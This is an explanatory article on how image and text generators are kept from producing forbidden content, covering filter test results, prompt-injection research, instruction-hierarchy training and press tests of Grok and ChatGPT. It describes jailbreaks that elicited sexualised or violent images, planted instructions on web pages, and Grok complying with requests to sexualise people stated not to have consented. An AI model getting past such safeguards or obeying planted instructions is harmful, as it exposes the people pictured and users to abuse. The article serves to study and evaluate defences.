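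In April 2026, OpenAI published tests of Images 2.0 that show how much each layer contributed. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images in all its safety categories, including sexual content, and generated the pictures. An automated grader then graded each picture ten times and took the consensus. For every picture graded as a violation, OpenAI recorded whether the prompt layer, the image layer or both would have stopped it. It ran the test in the standard "instant" mode and in a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request before making the picture.

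In the table, the counts for "both layers" and "image layer only" follow from OpenAI's published totals by subtraction.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image layer only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |
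| Miss rate of the combined layers | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Safe output, as a share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

In instant mode, the image layer caught 87.3% of the forbidden pictures and the prompt layer caught 77.2%. If the layers had failed independently, both would have missed about 2.9% of the pictures, or 20 (0.127 × 0.228 × 685). Both actually missed 27. The prompt layer caught 69% of the pictures that the image layer missed, compared with 78% of those it caught, so the two layers tended somewhat to miss the same pictures. Vassilev and colleagues had warned of such overlapping failures, but the effect here was small.

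The filters stopped 96.1% of the pictures that broke a rule. The 99.1% figure is higher because it also counts 2,427 pictures that broke no rule. Both figures depend on the grader. If the grader misses the same kinds of picture as the safety model, those pictures count as safe and the miss rate looks lower than it is.

OpenAI published separate results for sexual content for Images 2.5. It compared two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on the same prompts.

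| Model | Prompts tested | Safe image | Blocked | Forbidden image not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | Sexual | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0 | Sexual | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | All categories | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | All categories | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

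Between 10% and 15% of the sexual prompts led to a safe picture, so preventing unsafe ones depended almost entirely on the filters. In every other category, the share was at least 72%, perhaps because the generator made something milder than the prompt asked for. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The sexual prompts may have been blunter, or the first check may have stopped most of them before the generator could produce a harmless picture.

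Sunburst let through a quarter as much forbidden sexual imagery as Images 2.0 did, but OpenAI notes that none of the differences in forbidden images shown was statistically significant. The percentages in the table fit a set of 193 sexual prompts, with one forbidden picture getting past the filters for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0. If 193 is the right number of prompts, the best and worst results differ by three pictures, and Sunburst's true rate could be nearly 3% despite its single miss.

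Results from different cards can't be read as a trend either. Images 2.0 missed about 0.9% of all images in its own card's instant-mode test and 1.64% in the later comparison. For Images 2.6, Arab 48 reports that forbidden output got past the safeguards in 1.72% of cases for Sunburst and 2.14% for Flare, on 3,077 difficult prompts. Those rates are higher than the 2.5 card's, but OpenAI found no statistically significant overall difference when it compared the new versions with their 2.5 counterparts, so the increase is probably due to a change in the test. The company adds that such rates don't measure how often forbidden material reaches users, who mostly ask for other things.

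Neither the 2.0 nor the 2.5 card gives a rate of wrongful refusal. In the 2.0 test, OpenAI counted the prompt layer's blocks only for pictures that broke the rules, and it doesn't report how many of the 2,427 acceptable pictures the same layer would have stopped. The 2.5 test counts any blocked prompt as a success, even if the picture would have been harmless. A filter that blocked every request would get a perfect safety score on either test. People make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's services, so one wrongful block for every thousand pictures would amount to 4 million a week.

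### How refusal training differs

Unlike all these filters, refusal training adjusts the main model's weights until the model is more likely to decline a forbidden request than to comply. The refusal then comes from the same calculation that produces every other answer, with no separate score or threshold controlling it.

A model can write the milder version of a steamy story that the Model Spec recommends, whereas a filter can only withhold the story. OpenAI calls answers that serve the acceptable part of a request "safe completions". Their effect is visible in the thinking mode of Images 2.0, where OpenAI trained the model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. In that mode, 6.7% of generated pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in instant mode.

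The filters then did worse on what remained. Their combined miss rate rose from 3.9% to 12.5%, and the prompt layer alone caught only 47.8% of the forbidden pictures. A plausible reason is that the model had already handled the obvious requests, leaving the filters with the ambiguous ones. Forbidden pictures that got past the filters made up almost the same share of all generated images in both modes, at about 0.9% and 0.8%. Thinking mode would therefore look three times as dangerous if judged only by the filters' miss rates, but safer if judged only by what the generator produced.

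Refusal training is also harder to adjust than a filter. An engineer can make a filter stricter on sexual content by lowering one threshold without changing the others, but a model's refusals can shift whenever the provider retrains it. OpenAI tests its text models with challenging prompts and publishes a score for each category, where higher is better. For sexual content, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.836 at first, 0.989 after an update in May 2026 and 0.970 after another in June. GPT-5.6 Sol, in its August version, scored 0.914. A deployer that relied only on the model's refusals would have had noticeably different protection from one version to the next, even if its own product hadn't changed.

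Such scores have the same weakness as the image results if they count only unsafe answers, because a model can raise them by refusing more. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses harmless ones less often. Both measures are the right ones to report, and it would be useful to have them for the filters too. The claim covers harmful requests in general, so it doesn't show how Astra handles a nurse's question about sexual health or a novelist's love scene.

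Developers of image generators can also remove a concept such as nudity from the generator's weights so that it can no longer draw that concept well. Like refusal training, this changes the model itself. OpenAI also uses classifiers before training to reduce explicit material in the data from which its image models learn. The *Sora 2 System Card* describes safeguards for OpenAI's video model that build on those for its earlier image generator. A model trained on fewer explicit pictures should be worse at making them, but it may also be worse at drawing the human body, which is what the life-drawing class needs.

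## Why can a prompt defeat a filter?

A language model takes in its rules and everything else it reads as a single stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. Suppose a cinema runs a chatbot about films, and its system prompt forbids the model to reveal endings. A visitor asks whether a new thriller is worth seeing, and the chatbot looks up a review on a web page that also contains an instruction telling chatbots to give the ending away. The model may follow that instruction, even though the visitor didn't write it and the cinema's rule was clear. A rule against nudity can fail in the same way.

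### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection, the database attack that gave prompt injection its name. A website sends the database a command with an empty slot, and separately sends the text that a customer typed. The database treats that text as a value to look up, even if it looks like a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this remedy has no equivalent in a language model. The Centre published his post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025. A database processes commands and values differently, so engineers can keep the two apart. A language model uses all its input in the same way, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers put markers around the system prompt and the user's message, but the model processes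 the markers as tokens too. It has learned to give some marked text more weight, but nothing forces it to do so every time.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that a less powerful party tricks into using its power on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to use ordinary software to limit what the model can do, and to avoid language models where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also warns against relying on filters that block known attack phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase.

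Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured the problem with harmless questions. In one test, the model has to decide whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the text ends by asking what a group of crows is called. A model that treats the text as data only classifies it. If the answer contains the word "murder", the model has obeyed the question. The researchers placed each question once among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once in the data, where it shouldn't. They then calculated a separation score:

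separation = (questions answered only when among the instructions) / (all questions answered when among the instructions)

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions when they appear in its instructions, and still answers 54 of those 90 when they appear in the data. It ignored the other 36, so its separation score is 36/90, or 40%, where perfect separation would be 100%. On a set of 9,160 cases, none of the models tested achieved high separation. Rewording the prompt or training the models further either helped little or made them less useful. Ordinary refusal training doesn't address this, because it teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and a question about crows is harmless. The model should ignore it only because it appears in the data.

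In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model. A standard model turns each token into a vector, and the word "reveal" starts with the same vector in a system prompt as on a web page. ASIDE rotates the vectors of data tokens by a quarter turn, two numbers at a time, so that (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3). The new vector is at right angles to the old one, which lets the model distinguish data from instructions starting at its first layer. Averaged over several models, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another, without any training on attacks.

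That is about as close to a parameterised query as a language model has come, but a 28.1% success rate for injections is still high. The method also requires the software to identify in advance which text is data. An email program can mark the emails as data, but a general chatbot often can't separate the two, because a user can paste a chapter of a novel and ask for a translation in the same message.

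Only some content filters share this problem. A word list or a trained classifier doesn't follow instructions, so a message can't cancel its rules, although the message may still score too low to be blocked. A filter built on a language model reads its policy and the item it must judge in one prompt, so, like the main model, it has no boundary between instructions and the text it processes. Every kind of filter is also limited by what content it can interpret and what content engineers give it.

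### A filter that understands less than the model

A provider runs its filter on every message, so it has a reason to keep the filter small and cheap to run. The main model may then be better than the filter at interpreting allusions or less common languages, and may answer a request whose meaning the filter failed to detect.

A prompt may also defeat a filter because the filter learned to recognise something else. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of Meta's filter. The filter flagged 85% of the violations in the researchers' own set, but only 54% of the instructions planted in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools. It wrongly blocked about one in ten permitted items in both. Meta trained Llama Guard to recognise harmful content, and an instruction can be unauthorised without looking harmful. A larger filter with the same training might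 therefore do little better on AgentDojo. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that guard models had more misses than false alarms, and that their results also varied widely between categories of risk. A good average could hide a poor result for sexual content.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) proposes detecting harm from the main model's internal states, which a separate filter can't see. It argues that by the time an external filter checks the response, "the attack has already succeeded". This objection is serious for an agent that may already have sent an email, but weaker for a chatbot that has drawn an explicit picture, because an output filter can still withhold the picture.

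When an input filter misreads a request that the main model interprets correctly, refusal training may still lead the model to refuse. An output filter has a good chance of catching explicit images, because a nude figure looks much the same whatever wording produced it. It is less likely to catch explicit text if the answer is as obscure as the request. A designer can use a stronger model as the filter, at least for requests that a small filter can't classify confidently. A copy of the main model would interpret requests as well as the original does, but it may share the original's blind spots.

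### Meaning that builds over a conversation

The message "And what happens next?" is harmless by itself, but after a long exchange about a thriller's final scene, it is a request for the ending. A filter that receives only the latest message can't distinguish between these cases, however capable it is.

Models themselves are also less safe over several messages. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) tested three models on harmful aims stated in a single message and on the same aims pursued over a simulated conversation. All three gave more harmful answers in the conversations. A provider that tests its chatbot one message at a time will therefore overestimate how safe the chatbot is.

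Filters that read the whole conversation already exist. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that Llama Guard can classify messages within a conversation, and reports tests of two guard models and a general language model on complete transcripts. All three separated safe from unsafe conversations almost perfectly, but the conversations were synthetic and the test may have been easy.

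Detection was less accurate on a harder test. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that condenses each message into a short representation and then looks for patterns across them. On 14,038 conversations, it reached an F1 score of 0.94, 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7, with half as many false alarms. F1 combines the share of attacks that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If both shares were 94%, the detector would miss 6% of attacks. In ordinary traffic, where attacks are much rarer than in a benchmark, a larger share of its alarms would be false.

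The simplest change a designer can make is to send the filter the whole conversation, but the amount of text it processes then grows quickly. A filter that rereads everything after each of ten equally long messages processes 55 messages' worth of text instead of 10. Condensing earlier messages, as Hu and colleagues do, avoids much of that processing but may lose a detail that matters later.

An output filter can catch some of these failures without the conversation history, because the final answer may be plainly explicit on its own. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence that checks both the conversation and each response. It includes the response on the grounds that models recognise harmful material better when judging it than when writing it. To catch a series of mild answers that becomes explicit only when read together, a filter would still need access to the earlier ones.

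### A harmless request with a forbidden result

Suppose the visitor asks which characters return in the thriller's sequel. The question doesn't mention the ending, but an honest answer reveals who survives. Even a perfect input filter could find nothing to block, because the forbidden information appears only in the answer.

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested conflicts like this with everyday rules. In one case, the system prompt forbids the word "example", and the user either asks the model to say it or asks for "a couple of examples" of something. Across 32 model configurations, the models followed their rules 85.8% of the time when the user directly asked for a violation, and 83.1% when the user asked for something that would lead to one. This average difference is small, and it varied by model. Grok 4.20 dropped from 96.3% to 86.3%, while Qwen 3 235B, one of the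 weakest models, did better on the indirect requests.

Images depend more on the output filter, since a written description leaves the generator to fill in most of the picture. In OpenAI's instant-mode test of Images 2.0, 19% of the forbidden pictures were caught only by the image layer. A better input filter might have detected clues in some of those prompts, but the rest required a check of the picture itself.

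An output filter is the only content filter that can catch this kind of failure, so the designer should run one on every answer, even when the input filter rated the request safe, and withhold the answer until the check is complete. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) proposes intervening earlier. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it over many steps until a picture appears. Han and Lee's method checks the intermediate steps for signs of explicit or violent content and trains the generator to produce a safe image instead. The user might then get a usable picture in cases where a filter could only have blocked the result, though a check on the finished image would still be useful for catching anything the method misses.

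### Untrusted text in a trusted place

The art centre's chatbot keeps a note that a visitor prefers large print. An engineer might paste such notes into the system prompt, where the model will reliably take them into account. But the notes contain whatever the visitor told the chatbot, so the visitor can write in a place the centre meant to reserve for its own instructions. Training teaches models to give more influence to text with a privileged label, so *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats correct labelling of text as a security requirement.

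McCauley and colleagues distinguish between supplying text for a task and delegating authority. If the cinema uses its system prompt to tell the chatbot to obey a separate permission checker, the checker's decisions carry the cinema's authority. A supposed checker decision on a web page has no authority, even if it reaches the model by the same route.

Filters can also fail when nobody has injected malicious text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved Wikipedia documents to the text that guard models classified. These harmless documents made the models more likely to classify questions as safe, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more unsafe questions. Giving a filter more context to help with conversations can therefore weaken it if much of that context is irrelevant.

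If an output filter checks only the finished picture against the provider's policy, it is immune to instructions hidden in stored notes or web pages. But it may need to see the user's request to recognise a legitimate exception, such as a request to translate a sex scene. A reasonable compromise is to show the filter the request and the output, both labelled as material to judge, and leave out the retrieved pages.

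The more basic repair is to label each piece of text according to who could have written it. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers Wallace, Xiao and colleagues advise developers to put their own instructions in the system message and supply third-party text separately. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion involving Willison that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. If a chatbot had an adult mode, for example, the application could read the user's status from the account record and keep that setting out of the model's control, so a stored note claiming that the user is an adult would not change it.

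### Teaching models to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues wanted the model itself to respect such labels. Their instruction hierarchy ranks the system message above the user's message and puts text from web pages and other tools at the bottom. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is consistent with the higher ones. If the cinema's visitor asks for an answer in Spanish, the chatbot should comply, because the cinema's rule is only about endings.

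Researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize higher-ranked instructions, using two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they split a request into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and taught the model to carry out the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they taught it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused more often on two sets of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks. The researchers wrote that the model was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

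OpenAI has since added a rank for developers. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define how a model should apply it. The model starts with all possible answers and goes down the ranks, keeping only the answers that each instruction allows. If an instruction would leave no answers at all, the model ignores it. In symbols, where Bᵢ is the set of answers left after rank i and Cᵢ is the set that rank i allows:

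Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model can follow both the cinema's rule against revealing the ending and the visitor's request for an answer in Spanish. The web page's instruction to reveal the ending conflicts with the cinema's rule, so the model should ignore it.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini to do this, using a second model that kept generating new conflicting messages. They then ran an adaptive test, paying 127 people to try to make the model break simple rules, with a bounty for success. In one version, the same model also served as an output filter, processing the whole conversation and classifying whether the answer followed the hierarchy.

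| System tested | Tasks on which testers succeeded | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 33 |
| GPT-5 Mini after hierarchy training | 11.7% | 52 |
| The same, with the output filter | 7.1% | 43 |

The training cut the success rate by about two thirds even though the testers tried harder, and the output filter reduced it further. People still succeeded on one task in fourteen against the best-protected version. The rules were things like avoiding a certain word, so the figures don't show how often a filter would miss explicit content. The trained model also did slightly worse in ordinary chat, winning 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model instead of 71%.

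A jailbreak of a bare model doesn't conflict with any higher-ranked instruction, so the instruction hierarchy doesn't apply. Another test by Guo and colleagues is more relevant to sexual content. They put a safety policy in the system prompt, so a forbidden request did conflict with it, and hierarchy training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. A request such as the one about the sequel may still get through, because the model has to notice a conflict before it can rank the instructions.

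A model that notices a conflict between instructions can still fail to follow the right one. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning and identifies three points of failure. A model can overlook an instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or rank them correctly and then give an answer that ignores the ranking. Training can help with the reasoning. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) reports gains of about 20 percentage points on conflicting instructions across several model families.

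Newer models vary greatly in how reliably they follow the higher-priority instruction. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, models followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time on average, but followed the user over text from a tool only 69.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the system prompt over the user 93.1% of the time and the user over tool text 100% of the time. The test scenarios were fixed, so the perfect score doesn't show how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts.

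Deployers who can't retrain a model can at least warn it in the system prompt that tool text may contain injected instructions. A detailed warning raised average compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the benefit depended heavily on the model. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%.

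## What have tests of deployed chatbots found?

A model that resists planted instructions in a laboratory may still produce forbidden pictures in a product, because the result also depends on the product's filters and on what users ask for. In December 2025, researchers sampled pictures from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI added safeguards in January 2026, and several newsrooms then tested the chatbot again.

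People use Grok mainly through the social network X, which has the same owner, and through Grok's own website and app. On X, a user could reply to anyone's photograph, mention @Grok and ask for an edited version, which @Grok then posted publicly. The website and app have an image and video tool called Grok Imagine, where pictures stay private by default. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European nonprofit, reports that in August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy" mode on the website that allowed adult content, including full nudity. It also describes how users on X increasingly asked @Grok to undress people in photographs, with these requests escalating throughout December.

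### Before and after the January safeguards

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 pictures, not selected for content, that @Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, classified what each picture showed, and Bouchaud got the same proportions when checking 100 of them by hand. In 53% of the pictures, people wore minimal clothing such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

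This sample can't be used to calculate a filter's miss rate because it contains only pictures that @Grok produced and leaves out every request that a filter or the model refused. The judge also looked at clothing, which is a poor measure of explicitness and doesn't show whether the person pictured consented. The 53% would include a beach picture that a user requested of herself as well as a picture of a stranger whom a user had @Grok undress.

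Other figures suggest that many requests were of the second kind. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were under someone else's post. These percentages cover all mentions of @Grok, of which perhaps only a quarter asked for a picture. But the most common words in the picture requests concerned women and clothing. Only 6% of the pictures showed a public figure whom Gemini could identify, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

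AI Forensics stresses that users "did not need to circumvent the system", because simple, direct requests worked. On 3 January, Musk responded publicly that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. Around 14 January, it announced technical measures to stop @Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

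By 13–14 January, AI Forensics found minimal clothing in fewer than 10% of @Grok's pictures. The fall from about half is too large to be explained by chance in sampling, but several things had changed at once. Verified users, who have a paid subscription, made 22% of the pictures before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards, so the two samples come from different groups of people. Bad publicity may also have discouraged some users from asking. The second sample dates from about the time of X's announcement, so if the announced measures caused the fall, X must have switched on at least some of them before announcing them.

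The fall more likely happened because X started to block many of these requests than because of the subscription rule alone. If the rule alone had caused it, fewer than 10% of the verified users' pictures would already have shown minimal clothing in December, and the figure for everyone else would have had to be at least 65% to produce an average of 53%. A gap that large is possible but hard to believe.

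AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations from Grok's own website and app and found that the "overwhelming majority" of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, including some deepfakes of political figures. The brief gives no exact percentage and doesn't explain how the researchers chose the conversations. If these were conversations that users chose to share, they may differ a good deal from private ones. The finding still shows that explicit output continued on the website after it had become much rarer on X.

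Desmarais, in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, dates that analysis to 19 January and adds a small test by her newsroom, Euronews Next, which asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January. Grok declined and wrote that nobody could "reliably generate naked or half-naked images" with it any more. That claim is weak evidence about the safeguards, because a chatbot's description of its own filters is generated text like any other, and the researchers had found plenty of such images the day before. The refusal itself still suggests that some safeguard was active on at least some requests. When Euronews Next asked xAI for comment, it received the automated reply "legacy media lies".

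### Journalists test Grok again

Reuters ran a more systematic test, and NDTV republished its report in full as *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent*. Nine reporters, six men and three women, gave the Grok chatbot fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, but never for full nudity or sex acts. They also invented stories in which the person in the photograph was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to have it altered.

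In the first round, on 14–16 January, Grok produced the sexualised picture in 45 of 55 cases (82%). In the second, on 27–28 January, it did so in 29 of 43 (67%). Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. Chance is a plausible explanation, because two rounds of this size would differ by that much about one time in ten even if Grok's true rate had stayed the same.

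This test is particularly informative because the reporters, in their invented stories, told Grok plainly that the person had not consented, which no filter can tell from a photograph. Grok usually complied anyway. In 31 of the 45 first-round successes, the reporters had also said that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that they would use the picture to degrade the person. An input filter that read the whole request would have had all the evidence it needed, and even a word list might have caught some of these requests.

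Over the two rounds, Grok failed to deliver the requested picture 24 times, but it returned a message calling the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others it gave a generic error, sent no answer, or drew a different person who appeared to be invented. Reuters often couldn't establish the reason. Some of these cases may have been software faults, so counting every missing picture as a working safeguard could overstate how well Grok's safeguards worked. xAI answered Reuters' detailed questions with the same stock phrase that Euronews Next received.

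Reuters sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images. Meta told Reuters that its tools would not comply with requests for non-consensual intimate imagery. OpenAI said it had safeguards and was closely monitoring use of its tools. Google's parent company, Alphabet, didn't respond. The difference from Grok is too large to be due to chance, but refusing every prompt on a short list doesn't show that a product never fails. Even if each rival received all 98 prompts, a product that failed on 3% of such requests would have about a 5% chance of passing every one.

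There is evidence that the rivals failed on other requests. Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, describes a WIRED report from December 2025, a month before the Reuters test. Users of Google's and OpenAI's chatbots had altered photographs of fully clothed women to show them in bikinis, often without the women's consent, and had traded techniques in a Reddit thread that has since disappeared. The two reports are compatible because Reuters stated its purpose openly and mostly measured whether a product declines an obvious request, whereas the Reddit users could try again and learn from one another. Mwende's account documents cases but gives no failure rate, so we cannot tell from it whether Google's or OpenAI's product was weaker.

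A reporter for The Verge tested Grok on photographs of himself some weeks after the scandal began. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that Grok removed his clothing in the app, in the chatbot on X and on the website, where he didn't need an account. Grok "rarely resisted", though it sometimes returned a blurred picture. He also found that it had added explicit detail he had not asked for. A test on one man's photographs is too small to estimate a failure rate, but it raises the possibility that xAI had tuned its safeguards to the publicised complaints, most of which concerned women. The blurred pictures suggest that an output filter examined the finished image and caught some of what the earlier checks had passed.

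### Grok from April to June 2026

NewsX's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Under Fire* reports that when NBC News looked at X again in April, it found dozens of sexualised images of real people that users had posted publicly over the previous month, and that some users had learned to get around the restrictions. X's safety team replied that it prohibits users from making non-consensual explicit deepfakes and from using its tools "to undress real people".

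WIRED ran a larger search in June. Its journalists went through hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, including celebrities and a politician, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Some of the material had appeared on X only days earlier. xAI and X didn't answer WIRED's questions, but the pictures soon disappeared from the site, and X took down the corresponding posts for breaking its rules.

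The website doesn't show when a user made a picture, so some of what WIRED found could predate the January safeguards. Finding those older pictures in June would show that xAI had failed to remove them, not that the new safeguards had failed to block them. The recent posts on X make it unlikely that all the pictures were old, but investigators can't use undated pictures to compare what the filter allowed before and after January.

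WIRED also sent some of the offending prompts to other products. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them. Gemini rejected one request but produced a picture of a celebrity for another. Google declined to comment. Henry Ajder, who has tracked explicit deepfakes for nearly a decade, told WIRED that xAI still had not brought Grok up to the standard of the other mainstream tools.

The same report contains the best evidence that Grok's safeguards had improved. Researchers who spoke to WIRED believed that the filters introduced since January had reduced the number of pictures that undress real people, and fewer such pictures were appearing on X. Users on Reddit and on deepfake forums had begun complaining about tighter moderation. Their complaints don't measure the improvement, but these users were trying to get the material and had no reason to make xAI look good. Together with the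 January fall on X, the complaints suggest that the safeguards did improve but still had many gaps.

Some of these findings don't show that a prompt defeated a filter. xAI permits more sexual content than its competitors, and Musk has said that Grok should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans". The table sorts the Grok findings by the three causes of explicit output described earlier.

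| Finding | Did the company's rules forbid it? | Did users need to get round a safeguard? | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| People undressed by @Grok on X, December 2025 | Not clearly, apart from general rules against abuse | No; plain requests worked | Missing safeguard |
| Sexualised pictures of Reuters reporters, January 2026 | X's new restriction covered public posts, and Reuters used the chatbot | No; the reporters stated the lack of consent | Missing or weak safeguard |
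| Explicit videos of apparently invented women, June 2026 | Only in part, since xAI allows some adult nudity | Sometimes | Permissive policy, with some bypass |
| Sexualised pictures of real women, April and June 2026 | Yes, where they were explicit or undressed someone | Yes, in at least some cases | Bypass, possibly mixed with older pictures |

The first two rows contain the largest numbers in the Grok record, but neither is good evidence about prompt injection. In December, users just asked for the edit, so a better defence against injection would have made little difference. Grok lacked a rule against the edit and a filter to enforce it. The later findings are closer to a true bypass, but they come from pictures that someone went looking for, so they can't be used to estimate how often the new filters fail.

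### Mindgard's tests of ChatGPT and Grok

In June 2026 Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI systems, reported that a simple prompt led ChatGPT to make sexualised and graphically violent pictures, although the prompt named no such subject. In the Grok cases, by contrast, users knew what they wanted. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site that republished the BBC's report, identifies the model as GPT-5.4. BBC journalists saw how the researchers prompted it and looked at some of the results, which included nudity. Mindgard had chosen the examples, and the BBC's report gives no count of attempts or successes.

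Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder and a professor at Lancaster University, told the BBC that the model had produced the images of "its own volition". When a prompt leaves the subject open, the model has to fill it in from patterns it learned in training, so the failure is less strange than that phrase suggests. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem, thinks the results reflect the training data. This is plausible, but the BBC doesn't report any test of it.

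Like the question about the thriller's sequel, the request contained little for an input filter to detect, so blocking the picture depended mostly on the output filter. That filter may have failed because it scored sexual content and violence separately. A picture that is moderately sexual and moderately violent could then fall below both thresholds, even though a person looking at the whole picture would reject it. OpenAI hasn't explained what went wrong, so this is a guess.

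Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated response. The researchers believe that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but that the block was easy to avoid. After the BBC contacted it, OpenAI said it had investigated and "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". It said it combined several layers of image protection with human review. The researchers replied that further small changes to the prompt still produced concerning pictures.

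If that is right, OpenAI probably fixed the problem mainly on the input side, where, as David C warned, an attacker can always rephrase. The BBC understood that OpenAI was also working to make the model less likely to generate images in response to the prompt. Nobody outside the company has published a test of the combined changes, so OpenAI's claim that it fixed the problem and Mindgard's claim that the fix failed are both largely without independent verification.

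Mindgard's second claim, which is more serious under OpenAI's rules, was that ChatGPT could still be made to produce nude deepfakes of real people. Mindgard had done this in earlier research, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But the researchers told the BBC that another approach worked, and showed it a new image as evidence. OpenAI's rules make no exception for such deepfakes, so a single success is a clear failure of the safeguards, though it doesn't show how many attempts were needed.

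Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and an expert in evaluating AI models, was not involved in the research. She called the companies' task "mountainous" and said that better protections lead to more sophisticated ways around them. Consistent with this, the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks in 2025 for every AI system it tested, across a range of harmful requests. It is therefore unsurprising that Mindgard found a jailbreak, but its result stands out because a user could encounter the output without wanting it.

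In July 2026 Mindgard reported that the technique also worked on Grok. Axios reviewed the prompt, which again never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content, and saw a video of a successful demonstration from the previous weekend (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*). Grok's images looked more stylised than ChatGPT's. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, didn't respond to a request for comment.

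Axios then tried the prompt itself, and Grok refused repeatedly. Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts may be true. If the prompt works one time in ten, a reporter who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing only refusals, while a researcher who tries it 50 times will almost certainly get at least one picture. The number of attempts would show whether this explains the different results, but Axios does not report it for its own test or for Mindgard's.

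Grok's nude pictures are also less clearly a jailbreak in the strict sense, because the same picture of an invented adult could break OpenAI's default rule but be allowed under xAI's. SpaceXAI warns in its terms that Grok may respond with sexual situations or violence if users choose certain features or type suggestive or coarse language. Mindgard says its prompt was not explicit, so someone who sent a similar prompt by chance would have had no reason to expect nude pictures, even on a product that allows them. Garraghan told Axios that the technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of a particular person, which would be a much clearer violation, but Axios reports no example.

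### Text models

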